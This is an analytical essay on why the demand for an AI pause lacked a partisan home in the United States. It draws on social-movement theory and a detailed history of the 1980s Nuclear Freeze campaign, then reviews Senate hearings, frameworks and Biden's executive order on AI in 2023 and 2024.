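# Political parties and the demand for an AI pause: why it lacked a partisan home, and what changed by the end of 2026

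## How parties and allies help or hinder a protest movement

An AI pause is a halt to the training of AI systems more capable than the best existing ones, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Supporters fear that companies will build machines nobody can control, and they want governments to stop work on frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) before that happens. PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, has campaigned for a pause. So has the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit whose open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt. Stop AI, a Californian group known for blocking the doors of AI companies, wants a permanent ban. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability.

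The demand for an AI pause has had wide public sympathy, but whether any political party has adopted it depends on the date and on what counts as adopting it. The groups calling for a pause cannot pass laws themselves, so they depend heavily on allies who hold power. Sociologists and political scientists have studied the role of such allies since about 1970, mostly in movements concerned with civil rights, peace and nuclear power.

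### Open and closed political systems

Their central idea is the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make collective action more or less likely to grow and succeed, such as access, allies, divisions among the elite and repression. An elite ally is a person or body with institutional power that backs a movement's demand, such as a legislator, a party leader or a church. Earlier scholars had looked mainly at movements' own resources, or at the new kinds of movement that appeared in Western Europe. Tarrow's *National politics and collective action* credited the research of the 1980s with putting politics back at the center.

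Eisinger (1972), in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1973, asked why some cities saw many protests and others none. He compared two hypotheses. Under the linear one, people protest where government shuts them out, so protest falls steadily as a city opens up. Under the curvilinear one, protest is rare both in closed cities, where people expect repression or no result, and in fully open ones, where they can ask for what they want. It peaks somewhere in between, where a group has won enough to see that officials can yield but not enough to be patient.

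To test this, Eisinger's assistants read six months of 1968 newspapers from 43 cities and recorded 120 protests against local government. He treated an elected mayor as an opening because mayors have to please voters, while city managers are professionals hired by the council. Eleven of the 17 cities with mayors had three or more protests, compared with eight of the 26 with managers. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. These findings count against the linear hypothesis. But protest was also more common where few people held managerial jobs, which Eisinger took as a rough sign that power was concentrated. The cities with the most incidents also combined a mayor with citywide council elections, which make it harder for minorities to win seats.

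The curve has had a long career for a finding this modest. Three features of city government together explained 17 percent of the variation in protest, and Eisinger himself wrote that the opportunity structure "plays only one small part". He also compared cities at a single moment and did not watch any of them open up. (Later summaries often describe the study as one of riots. Eisinger left riots out on purpose, because earlier work had found no link between them and city politics.)

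Others extended the idea from cities to whole countries and listed its dimensions. According to Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Tarrow identified three in 1983: how open formal access is, how stable political alignments are, and whether potential allies are available and what stance they take. In 1989 he added conflict within and among elites. In 1996 Doug McAdam proposed what he regarded as a consensus list: the openness of the political system, the stability of elite alignments, the presence of elite allies, and the state's capacity and propensity for repression. McAdam's list does not name parties, but they affect most of it because they can open or close the legislature to a demand, split over it, or supply the allies.

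*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) addresses the problem that a movement can get a hearing and still achieve nothing. It compares movements against nuclear power in four countries by whether the political system was open or closed to outside demands and whether the state was strong or weak at carrying out policy. Sweden was open and strong, France closed and strong, the United States open and weak, and West Germany closed and weak. Openness shaped tactics, with activists lobbying, litigating and running in elections where they found a way in and turning to confrontation where they found none. The state's ability to carry out policy affected what the movements achieved.

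Kriesi added a distinction that matters for AI, between reactive wins, where a movement stops something the government means to do, and proactive wins, where it gets the government to do something new. Weak states, with their federal layers, courts and divided powers, offer many places to block a decision, so reactive wins are easier there. Proactive wins are hard everywhere, because a strong state can act but can also refuse, while a weak one may agree and then fail to carry out what it promised. Blocking also has limits. Kitschelt noted that appeals courts in the United States and West Germany had never permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

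Public sympathy does not overcome these obstacles. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe, argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest was enough to change nuclear policy, and emphasises how the established parties behaved. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared 18 rich countries and found that public opinion, conflict among elites and institutions all mattered, but which mattered most depended on the movement's goal.

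### What an ally adds

When a senator or a party's leadership endorses a demand that only marchers had made, people who agreed but stayed at home have some reason to think that protesting might work. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) takes its main example from McAdam's history of the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* gave Black Americans a sense that the system could be changed, and supportive statements from Presidents Kennedy and Johnson made activism look more legitimate.

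An ally can also bring money, staff and the attention of reporters, which a movement of volunteers mostly lacks. Eisinger adopted the political scientist Michael Lipsky's view that protest by powerless people works by drawing in third parties who have resources, and that it reaches them through the news. On that view, a march that no newspaper covers achieves very little, and a senator can help because reporters cover senators' speeches.

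Legislators can also put a movement's demand on the agenda by introducing a bill, calling a hearing or forcing a vote, which outsiders cannot do. This helps, though less than it seems to at the time. In Eisinger's cities, officials met or spoke with protesters in 69 of 120 cases and made concessions in 18. Meyer cites a study of the Vietnam War that found the same pattern in Congress, where antiwar protest led to more votes on whether to continue the war but not to a vote to stop it.

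Allies can also protect people. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations gave civil rights workers some protection, and organizing became less dangerous. Where activists face no violence, the person most at risk may be the politician who speaks for them, who can lose donors, a committee seat or a primary election. A party that wants the demand in its program can offset some of these losses, but one that merely tolerates the demand will probably let the politician bear them alone.

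Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, tried to quantify some of these effects using yearly data on Black protest in the United States from 1955 to 1985. With a Democrat in the White House, the expected rate of protest was 76 percent higher, other things equal, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights also rose. The protest figure is shaky because it rests on 31 yearly observations and misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

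Having allies in power may also reduce protest. In the same data, each additional Black member of Congress was associated with a 15 percent lower protest rate, and protest also fell as the civil rights budget grew. Meyer and Minkoff suggest that such gains made lobbying and elections more attractive than protest. That shift may make sense for activists who are getting what they want. It becomes a problem when the party adopts a weaker version of their demand and they go to work on its campaigns. This is called "absorption" here, and the Nuclear Freeze campaign risked it when Democrats took up its cause in the 1980s. Help from allies can also divide a movement. After Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, some organizations split over how much their new access was worth.

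### When exclusion mobilizes people

In the accounts above, allies and political openings help a movement grow, at least up to a point. Other researchers predict nearly the opposite. Meyer studied American campaigns against nuclear weapons across the postwar decades and found that they reached a wide public when government policy looked most warlike and the ordinary routes to influence seemed closed. The marches dwindled when the White House welcomed activists and the State Department employed visible advocates of arms control. He saw similar patterns among environmentalists and on both sides of the abortion dispute.

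Meyer reconciles the two predictions by returning to Eisinger's curve. Groups with little political standing need an opening before they can mobilize. Middle-class peace and environmental activists already have some access, and they turn from lobbying to street protest only when the news is bad and they are shut out. Their movement is therefore easiest to build when it is least likely to change policy, and the most it can achieve then may be to stop things getting worse.

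Campaigners for an AI pause seem closer to the peace activists than to the civil rights movement, since many are educated professionals and some know the AI industry from the inside. If so, a sympathetic majority in Congress might lead to more meetings and smaller demonstrations.

It is hard to say how often each pattern occurs. Meyer reports a test in which the sociologist Jeff Goodwin had a team code one hundred books about movements for McAdam's four dimensions. At least one dimension appeared in 59 of them. Growing access featured far more often under undemocratic governments than in democracies, although scholars had built the theory mostly on democracies. In at least a third of the cases where opportunities mattered, they mattered because they were shrinking. The exact proportions deserve little weight, because the coders often disagreed and the sample included artistic movements that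 made no demands on any government. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) examines both openings and threats over half a century. The openings include divided government, when no single party controls the whole government. Taken with Meyer and Minkoff's result, this suggests that a movement may gain from competition between the parties as well as from the success of one.

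### Can the theory be wrong?

If a friendly president and a hostile one both count as opportunities, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Goodwin and Jasper (1999) made the best-known version of this objection in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*. They argued that if political opportunity means whatever affects people's chance to act together, then movements need it by definition, but that a narrow definition like McAdam's fails to explain particular movements. They pointed out that other contributors to the volume in which McAdam published his list kept adding items of their own, such as the legitimacy of the state and the international environment. Their extreme case was a study of the American movement against Ronald Reagan's Central America policy, which counted the policy itself among the movement's opportunities.

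They also objected that a political opening has no effect if nobody notices it, so what activists believe about their chances may matter more than their actual chances.

Tarrow, in *Paradigm Warriors* (1999), answered that such critics caricature a varied body of research. Ruud Koopmans, another scholar in the field, conceded more to them. The same variable, such as repression or a left-wing government, sometimes has opposite effects in different studies, and Koopmans thought that using the concept more precisely could solve only part of the problem. In the two comparative schemes above, for example, Kitschelt classed West Germany as closed, while Kriesi, who looked only at formal institutions, called it quite open.

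Meyer and Minkoff replied that researchers should state which outcome an opportunity is supposed to explain, whether protest, the founding of organizations, or policy. Researchers should also separate conditions that matter to one cause from those that matter to all, and decide whether an opportunity works by actually shifting power or by sending activists a signal. Meyer and Minkoff wanted a theory that would let people identify opportunities "prospectively", before protest begins, as well as opportunities that activists missed.

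Meyer and Minkoff's civil rights data show how much the findings depend on the outcome and model chosen. In one version of the model, mentions of civil rights in the president's State of the Union address were associated with more protest but fewer new organizations. Having a Democratic president raised protest in the model of real power shifts but had no clear effect in the model of signals. Someone who chose the outcome and model after seeing the results could support almost any explanation. Meyer and Minkoff studied past events, so they demonstrated careful measurement more than an ability to predict, but the rule they recommend is useful for the AI case. Anyone who wants to claim that a pause had, or lacked, a party behind it should define what that means before looking at the record.

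### Why a party takes up an issue

Opportunity theory describes parties from the movement's side. Parties themselves think mostly about votes, and a useful concept for understanding their choices is issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, proposed that campaigns matter because they set the criteria by which voters choose. Candidates cannot easily change voters' opinions of the parties, but they can influence which issues voters think about. They therefore stress issues on which voters already prefer them and avoid those that favor the opponent, as when an American Democrat talks about health care and a Republican about crime.

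An issue that neither party owns can stay that way. Candidates gain little by raising it, so they seldom do, and voters then have little basis for judging who would handle it better. Ownership also sways votes only among people who think the issue is important. If many people tell pollsters they are worried about an issue but few vote on it, a party has little to gain by opposing a rich industry over it.

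Voters may define an issue broadly when they judge which party owns it. A party could earn trust on "AI" because of what it says about jobs or electricity bills without ever backing a pause, and a poll on which party people trust on AI would not show whether a pause was the reason.

### Four tests of a partisan home

A demand has a partisan home, as the term is used here, when a party passes four tests.

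1. **Its leaders commit.** The demand appears in the platform, in the leadership's announced agenda or in the program of its presidential candidate. A bill from one senator does not count, however famous the senator.
2. **Voters give it credit.** People who care about the issue say that this party handles it better than the other, and they have the demand itself in mind.
3. **Its legislators vote together.** When the demand comes to a vote, the great majority of the party's members support it, in a form that would bind someone.
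4. **It protects its champions.** When opponents spend money against a legislator because of the demand, the party answers with money, endorsements and committee posts.

A party can pass one test and fail the next. Its leaders may commit to something its members then vote down, or its members may vote for a measure because they know it will fail in the other chamber. The fourth test is the hardest to apply, since parties help incumbents for many reasons and rarely say which one was decisive. It is also the most likely to reveal a commitment that required no sacrifice. A movement that fails all four tests may still have elite allies, even powerful ones, who act on their own. A movement is not necessarily better off with a partisan home, since supporters of the other party may come to oppose the demand because they associate it with their rivals.

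### Four demands that are easy to confuse

The tests are useless without agreement on what the demand is. Politicians who want to "rein in AI" may mean any of these:

| Demand | What it would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of more capable frontier systems, for a time or until developers meet stated conditions | Use of existing models |
| Superintelligence ban | Building AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, permanently or until developers meet stated conditions | Frontier work short of that line |
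| Testing and licensing rules | Models that fail a required test or lack a licence | Everything that passes |
| Data-center moratorium | Construction of AI data centers in a particular place | Training in existing centers and in other places |

The distinction between a pause and other AI rules is not always clear. A licensing rule would work as a pause if no company could meet its conditions. A superintelligence ban requires someone to decide where the line lies, and if a regulator drew it cautiously, the ban would halt much the same work as a pause. But a vote for testing is usually a vote to let frontier development continue under supervision, so it would be a mistake to count it as support for a pause.

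Kriesi's distinction also separates the data-center moratorium from the rest. A data center needs land, power and usually a local permit, so a town that wants to stop one can often refuse. A federal system with many points of access makes reactive wins like this comparatively easy, and the people who seek them may care only about their electricity bills. A national pause can't be won this way, because an American company doesn't need a licence to begin training a model, as it would to build a reactor. Congress would have to create the power to refuse, and would have to do so against companies that are already building.

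## The Nuclear Freeze campaign and the Democratic Party, 1980 to 1987

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign is a precedent for a movement that wanted to halt a dangerous technology and won over a major American party. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Four years after it began, the Democrats wrote a freeze into their presidential platform. The two governments never negotiated one, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

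### A simple demand spreads

In the late 1970s, peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher who ran a small institute in Massachusetts, told them in December 1979 that most Americans would support a halt if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her institute and three peace organizations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Forsberg also helped draft a four-year plan for the campaign to win over peace groups, then churches and other large organizations, then Middle America, and to enter electoral politics only at the end.

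Activists in western Massachusetts collected 12,000 signatures and put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. Voters in 59 of 62 towns there approved it. Ronald Reagan won the presidency on the same day, and the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried in those districts, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on the Reagan White House's papers.

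Reagan then gave the campaign much of its momentum. His administration planned the largest peacetime military buildup in American history and was slow to open talks on long-range weapons, and some of its officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. This fits Meyer's finding that peace movements grow when policy looks warlike. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. In a national poll the next month, cited in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, 74 percent were in favor and 18 percent against. On June 12 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen.

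Wisconsin voters approved a freeze that September, and voters in eight of nine states did so in November, with Arizona the exception. The freeze won 25 of the 28 state and local votes held in November, according to *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982). Wittner's longer list, which includes Wisconsin and more cities and counties, covers about a third of the American electorate. But in California, where the White House and its allies fought the measure, it passed by only 52 percent to 48. Polls on a halt may therefore overstate the support that would survive an organized campaign against it, although California was only one state and was Reagan's own.

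### The Catholic bishops

Most large religious bodies endorsed the freeze. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops probably worried the White House more than any of the campaign's other allies. In November 1982, 276 bishops debated a draft of *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, and they adopted the final version in May 1983. They condemned the arms race, rejected talk of "winnable" nuclear wars and accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step toward disarmament.

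Reagan narrowly won the Catholic vote in 1980, by 47 percent to 46, and according to Maar his party lost seven percent of it in the 1982 midterms. The administration avoided attacking the bishops, and officials claimed to agree with their letter. Vernon Walters, a Catholic diplomat, went to the Vatican, reportedly to have the bishops restrained, though the purpose is disputed. An unsigned memo from December 1982 proposed splitting the bishops by talking about abortion instead. Conservative Catholics held their own conference against the freeze.

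The bishops gave the campaign moral standing with voters whom peace groups seldom reached, and they did not have to face election. Evangelical leaders were less united. Billy Graham spoke for the freeze and Jerry Falwell campaigned against it, while a Gallup poll found evangelical Christians in favor by more than three to one. Reagan argued against the freeze in his "evil empire" speech to the National Association of Evangelicals in March 1983.

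### What Congress did with it

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on March 10, 1982. Edward Markey and the Republican Silvio Conte introduced the same text in the House. Reagan endorsed a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would first cut their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. The Jackson-Warner resolution had 61 sponsors in the Senate, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Reagan could now say that he also favored a freeze, and Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the dispute had become about whether to freeze or cut first.

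The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an immediate freeze 28 to 8. On August 5, 1982, the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with Reagan's version, which then passed 273 to 125. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* reported that the White House had largely ignored the matter until the last days, when it contacted virtually every wavering member.

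Democrats gained House seats that November, and freeze supporters credited their movement with 20 to 30 of them, though the deep recession more simply explains most of those gains. In December the House cut $988 million for the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, from the defense budget. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history and credited the freeze. That is only partly convincing, because a Senate subcommittee had already voted 9 to 0 against MX money in March 1982, on the grounds that the administration had not decided where to base the missile. Lowenthal and Freedman considered that objection unrelated to the freeze. Congress also only delayed the money.

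The new House passed a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, after more than 40 hours of debate over seven weeks. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. The Senate never passed a freeze resolution. Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to bills on the national debt in October 1983 and October 1984, and the Senate set it aside both times.

### How absorption worked

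Meyer gives the main account of what happened next. *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer 1993) uses the Freeze as a test case for how American political institutions cope with dissent, a capacity he traces to James Madison's ideas about government. His later essay *How to Save the World* explains the mechanism. Movements grow around simple demands. Officials respond with hearings, resolutions and negotiations, and people begin to think the government is dealing with the problem. Marching then seems less urgent, and a broad coalition becomes harder to hold together, even if the problem remains unsolved. Meyer considers this a better explanation than fatigue.

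The Freeze campaign became part of ordinary party politics, starting with congressional sponsors who stood to gain from it. Nearly three quarters of the public supported the idea, and it gave Democrats a short answer to Reagan on a subject where he was vulnerable. Some supporters of earlier arms treaties doubted that anyone could negotiate a full freeze but endorsed it to push Reagan into talks. In October 1983, Kennedy's side expected to lose the vote in the Republican Senate but, according to the National Academies, wanted every senator on record before the election year.

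The resolution became weaker as it gained sponsors and votes. Forsberg had wanted the two governments to stop immediately, but the Kennedy–Hatfield text had them "decide when and how" to stop. The version that passed the House in 1983 tied a freeze to "essential equivalence" between the two arsenals and provided for a vigorous American program of weapons research. *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* (NZPA-Reuter) reported that, just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a provision that would end the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set time. Reagan still opposed the result, although he called it "greatly improved" (Reagan Library, 1983). The resolution was advisory, since only a president can negotiate with a foreign government.

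That made it easy to vote for both the freeze and the MX. A member could say that the freeze would start when the Soviet Union agreed, and that until then the missile gave the Soviets a reason to negotiate. The table compares the main floor votes on the two questions. Most of the counts come from Voteview, an online database of congressional votes, and the rest come from Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) and the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985).

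| Date | Chamber | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 1982 | House | Replace the immediate freeze with reductions first | 204–202, replaced | Voteview |
| December 7, 1982 | House | Delete MX money | 245–176, deleted | Voteview |
| May 4, 1983 | House | Pass the amended freeze | 278–149, passed | Voteview |
| May 24, 1983 | House | Approve MX money | 239–186, approved | Voteview |
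| May 25, 1983 | Senate | Approve MX money | 59–39, approved | Voteview |
| July 20, 1983 | House | Strike MX purchases | 207–220, failed | Voteview |
| October 31, 1983 | Senate | Set aside the freeze | 58–40, set aside | Voteview |
| November 1, 1983 | House | Stop MX funding | 208–217, failed | Southern Changes |
| May 16, 1984 | House | Stop MX funding | 212–218, failed | Southern Changes |
| October 5, 1984 | Senate | Set aside the freeze | 55–42, set aside | Voteview |
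| March 1985 | House | Buy 21 more MX missiles | 217–210, approved | Los Angeles Times |

Given the vote totals, at least 82 of the House's 435 members must have voted for the freeze on May 4, 1983, and for the MX missile 20 days later. The Senate totals don't require any such overlap, and most of Kennedy's supporters there may well have opposed both the arms race and the MX.

At the end of 1983 the campaign tried to close this gap. Its national conference decided to ask Congress to stop funding warhead tests and the testing and deployment of new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Members of Congress could not support that and still vote for the MX missile, and fewer of them supported the freeze. By the spring of 1984 the freeze was one of several arms control proposals.

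Meanwhile the campaign had shifted from local organizing toward advertising and elections. In California, local groups had gathered more than 750,000 names, holding petition parties and selling a "Freeze Bar" popsicle on the beaches. The referendum campaign then spent about $2 million on advertising. Harold Willens, a wealthy backer, directed much of it, making decisions in Los Angeles and expecting the rest of the state to follow. One activist complained afterwards that the money had not built the kind of local network "that can generate 100 letters at a moment's notice". Press coverage fell quickly after 1983, according to Wittner. A new group, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan, and many activists spent 1984 working on the Democratic primaries, some for Jesse Jackson and others for the more cautious Walter Mondale.

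Mondale won the nomination on a platform that promised he would propose temporary, mutual halts on his first day in office. These would cover underground nuclear tests and the testing and deployment of several kinds of new weapon, as a step toward negotiating a complete freeze. The plan was narrower than Forsberg's proposal but more definite than the resolution the House had passed. Mondale never made arms control a defining issue of the election, though, and Reagan won 49 states.

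Maar blames politicians who wanted the freeze's popularity and then compromised on its content. The campaign thus lost control of its demand to the Democrats. Maar also blames Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield that he announced in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze. The plan let Reagan offer his own escape from nuclear war. A White House aide had advised in 1982 that the administration could not "co-opt" much of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language", and Reagan did take up some of the campaign's vocabulary.

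### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

Wittner thinks the Freeze largely succeeded. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met Western peace campaigners, became his negotiating partner in 1985. By the early 1990s, the two countries had cut their arsenals and stopped testing.

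There is good evidence that the White House was worried. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had seen the freeze as a political threat in the 1984 election. Jeffrey Knopf's 1998 book on how protest affected American arms control, which is on the same side of the debate, quotes the communications director David Gergen calling the freeze "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". The memos Maar found support this, though they are mainly about speeches, friendly commentators and Catholic voters. They show that the campaign changed how the administration talked, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what American negotiators offered.

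Other pressures also pushed Reagan toward arms control. He proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles from Europe in November 1981, four months before the freeze reached Congress. According to a History News Network article, he later recalled that his first secretary of state wanted early talks partly because support for disarmament was growing in Europe. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the European movement against NATO's missiles and the American freeze as distinct forces. When Wittner presented his thesis at the Wilson Center, a historian and a retired arms negotiator accepted most of it but disagreed on important points. Some of Reagan's biographers argue that he had hated nuclear weapons all along.

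The absorption and outside-pressure accounts can both be true. Maar lists Meyer's 1990 book on the Freeze, *A Winter of Discontent*, among the works that judge the movement effective, and Meyer thinks Reagan returned to arms control in response to it. The accounts differ mainly on how much the campaign won before it faded. Shrinking marches and softer speeches fit both accounts, so they cannot settle this. Internal records of negotiating decisions would help more, especially on long-range weapons, where European governments had less at stake. Evidence that officials changed an offer after a freeze vote and cited Congress or the coming election would support Wittner, while absorption would explain more if they changed only the wording of speeches.

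The timing of the large arms agreements suggests that Gorbachev and Reagan's own convictions mattered a great deal. The agreements came after 1984, when Reagan could not run again and the movement was shrinking, so electoral pressure on him should have eased. One piece of evidence for the movement's influence is that the MX missile's winning margin in the House fell from 53 votes in May 1983 to six a year later. Meyer warns against relying on officials' memoirs and interviews, since leaders seldom credit protesters for their decisions. He would look instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests.

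### Was the Democratic Party a partisan home?

By 1984 the freeze movement had about as much formal recognition as the Democratic Party could give it. The party endorsed the freeze at a national conference in the summer of 1982, and its platform and nominee backed it two years later, although the platform put temporary halts first.

It is less clear that voters gave the Democrats credit. The freeze was popular, but when Californians approved it in November 1982, they also elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the Senate. Petrocik's work on issue ownership would predict this, since a popular position does little for a party when voters choose on other grounds. Republicans' losses among Catholics are a weak sign that the issue hurt them, but the economy could also have caused those losses.

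Democrats stayed united only when the vote was symbolic. Illinois Issues (1983) reported that the state's delegation split on the freeze by party that year, except for one Democrat. But in May 1984, 72 House Democrats voted to keep the MX missile program going, 51 of them from the South, where the campaign had always been weaker. The result would have changed if four of them had voted the other way. The party narrowly fails this test when judged on measures that would have stopped a weapon.

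The Freeze offers little evidence of how a party treats politicians who champion a cause when an industry spends heavily to unseat them. Kennedy and Markey risked little by leading the movement because they represented Massachusetts, where it had started.

Overall the campaign had a partial home. It won the platform without winning a disciplined vote, and the platform came after the movement's peak.

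### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like Forsberg's movement, the campaign for an AI pause has a short demand and the sympathy of much of the public, and it faces a Republican president who opposes a halt and points to a foreign rival. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also compares the two. It puts protest's influence on Reagan's shift toward a freeze at 20 to 40 percent, and its influence on the later treaties at only 5 to 15 percent. These are rough personal judgments, but the gap between them fits the evidence above. The essay is pessimistic about winning a pause because the idea had few elite allies, and it considers protest more likely to raise public awareness.

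The biggest difference between the nuclear freeze and an AI pause is that governments owned nuclear weapons, while private companies train frontier AI largely with their own money. Congress paid for every American missile, so when the freeze resolution stalled, campaigners could ask for a smaller but binding measure, a cut in the MX budget, and they came within a few votes of getting it. Congress can't stop AI companies by refusing to fund them, so it would have to forbid the work. This is simpler in one respect, because American law can bind American companies without a treaty. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, for example, would impose legal prohibitions, whereas the 1983 resolution could only advise a president. Voting for such a bill would therefore be politically riskier for a legislator.

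*Go Mobilize*, another essay on the forum, looks for lessons in protests against genetically modified crops instead. These crops are more like AI in that private firms developed them, but the protests are less useful for understanding what happens when a national party adopts a demand.

Reagan's aides feared that the freeze campaign would hurt his chances of reelection. Donald Trump cannot run again, so an AI pause movement would have to threaten his party's next presidential candidate or its seats in Congress to put similar pressure on him.

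Verification was already difficult for the Freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman explained that satellites could count missile launchers and observe full test flights, but component tests and weapons production were much harder to detect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called verification "highly difficult, if not impossible". Training an AI system is more like producing a weapon than deploying one. A satellite can photograph a large data center, but it can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one. A regulator with legal powers could inspect a company's records inside the United States, but inspections between rival countries would require the kind of access that the Soviet Union had often resisted.

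## Bipartisan worry without a party owner, 2023 and 2024

The demand for an AI pause began as a request to companies. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" only if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. In a YouGov poll in early April, 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

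The signatories also listed measures that did not require a pause, including a new regulator, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A worried politician could therefore take up much of the letter without the pause, and over the next two years politicians in both parties did so.

### The Senate hears about a pause

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who had signed the letter. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican.

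Hawley raised the letter near the end and asked each witness whether to pause. None of them wanted to stop training new models, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He preferred to delay releasing products to very large numbers of people until outsiders had reviewed them. Altman wanted audits and safety standards instead of a "calendar-clock pause", and said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people write safety protocols, then moved on to his own idea of letting the public sue AI companies.

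The Democrats were blunter. Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "There will be no pause", arguing that no body existed to enforce one. This was an odd objection from a legislator, since Congress could have created such a body, and Altman had just proposed an agency to license the most capable systems. But Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the pause letter to draw attention to the problem. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that senators from both parties broadly agreed that regulation was needed but had not settled on what it should be.

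### Licenses, forums and an executive order

That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation. Under the text Senator Blumenthal's office released, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report accidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China. The framework did not call for a halt to development. The largest companies could probably have met its conditions, since Altman had testified that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. The two senators later introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight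 Legislation*.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held a closed forum with technology executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates in the same month. When he asked whether government needed to help regulate AI, everyone raised a hand, but they did not agree on licensing, according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). Elon Musk, one of the pause letter's best-known signatories, attended and thought the government should study AI before making rules.

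More than 60 senators attended the inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum, and Schumer mentioned "doomsday scenarios" to reporters afterwards. Senate Democrats published the transcript as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. In October, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, took part in a second forum, on supporting American innovation. The access that opportunity theorists consider so important got the campaigners a hearing.

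In May 2024, Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans published a policy plan based on the forums, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024). They wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. They also encouraged companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and to assess its risks. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the prospects for a comprehensive law before the November election looked grim.

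Another group of senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, focused on catastrophic risks. They proposed federal oversight of the largest models and would have required developers to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. But they also wanted any new rules to protect America's competitive edge, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office.

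President Joe Biden went further than Congress. His executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of safety tests. Companies did not need permission to train, and no model on the market was thought to have reached the threshold. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

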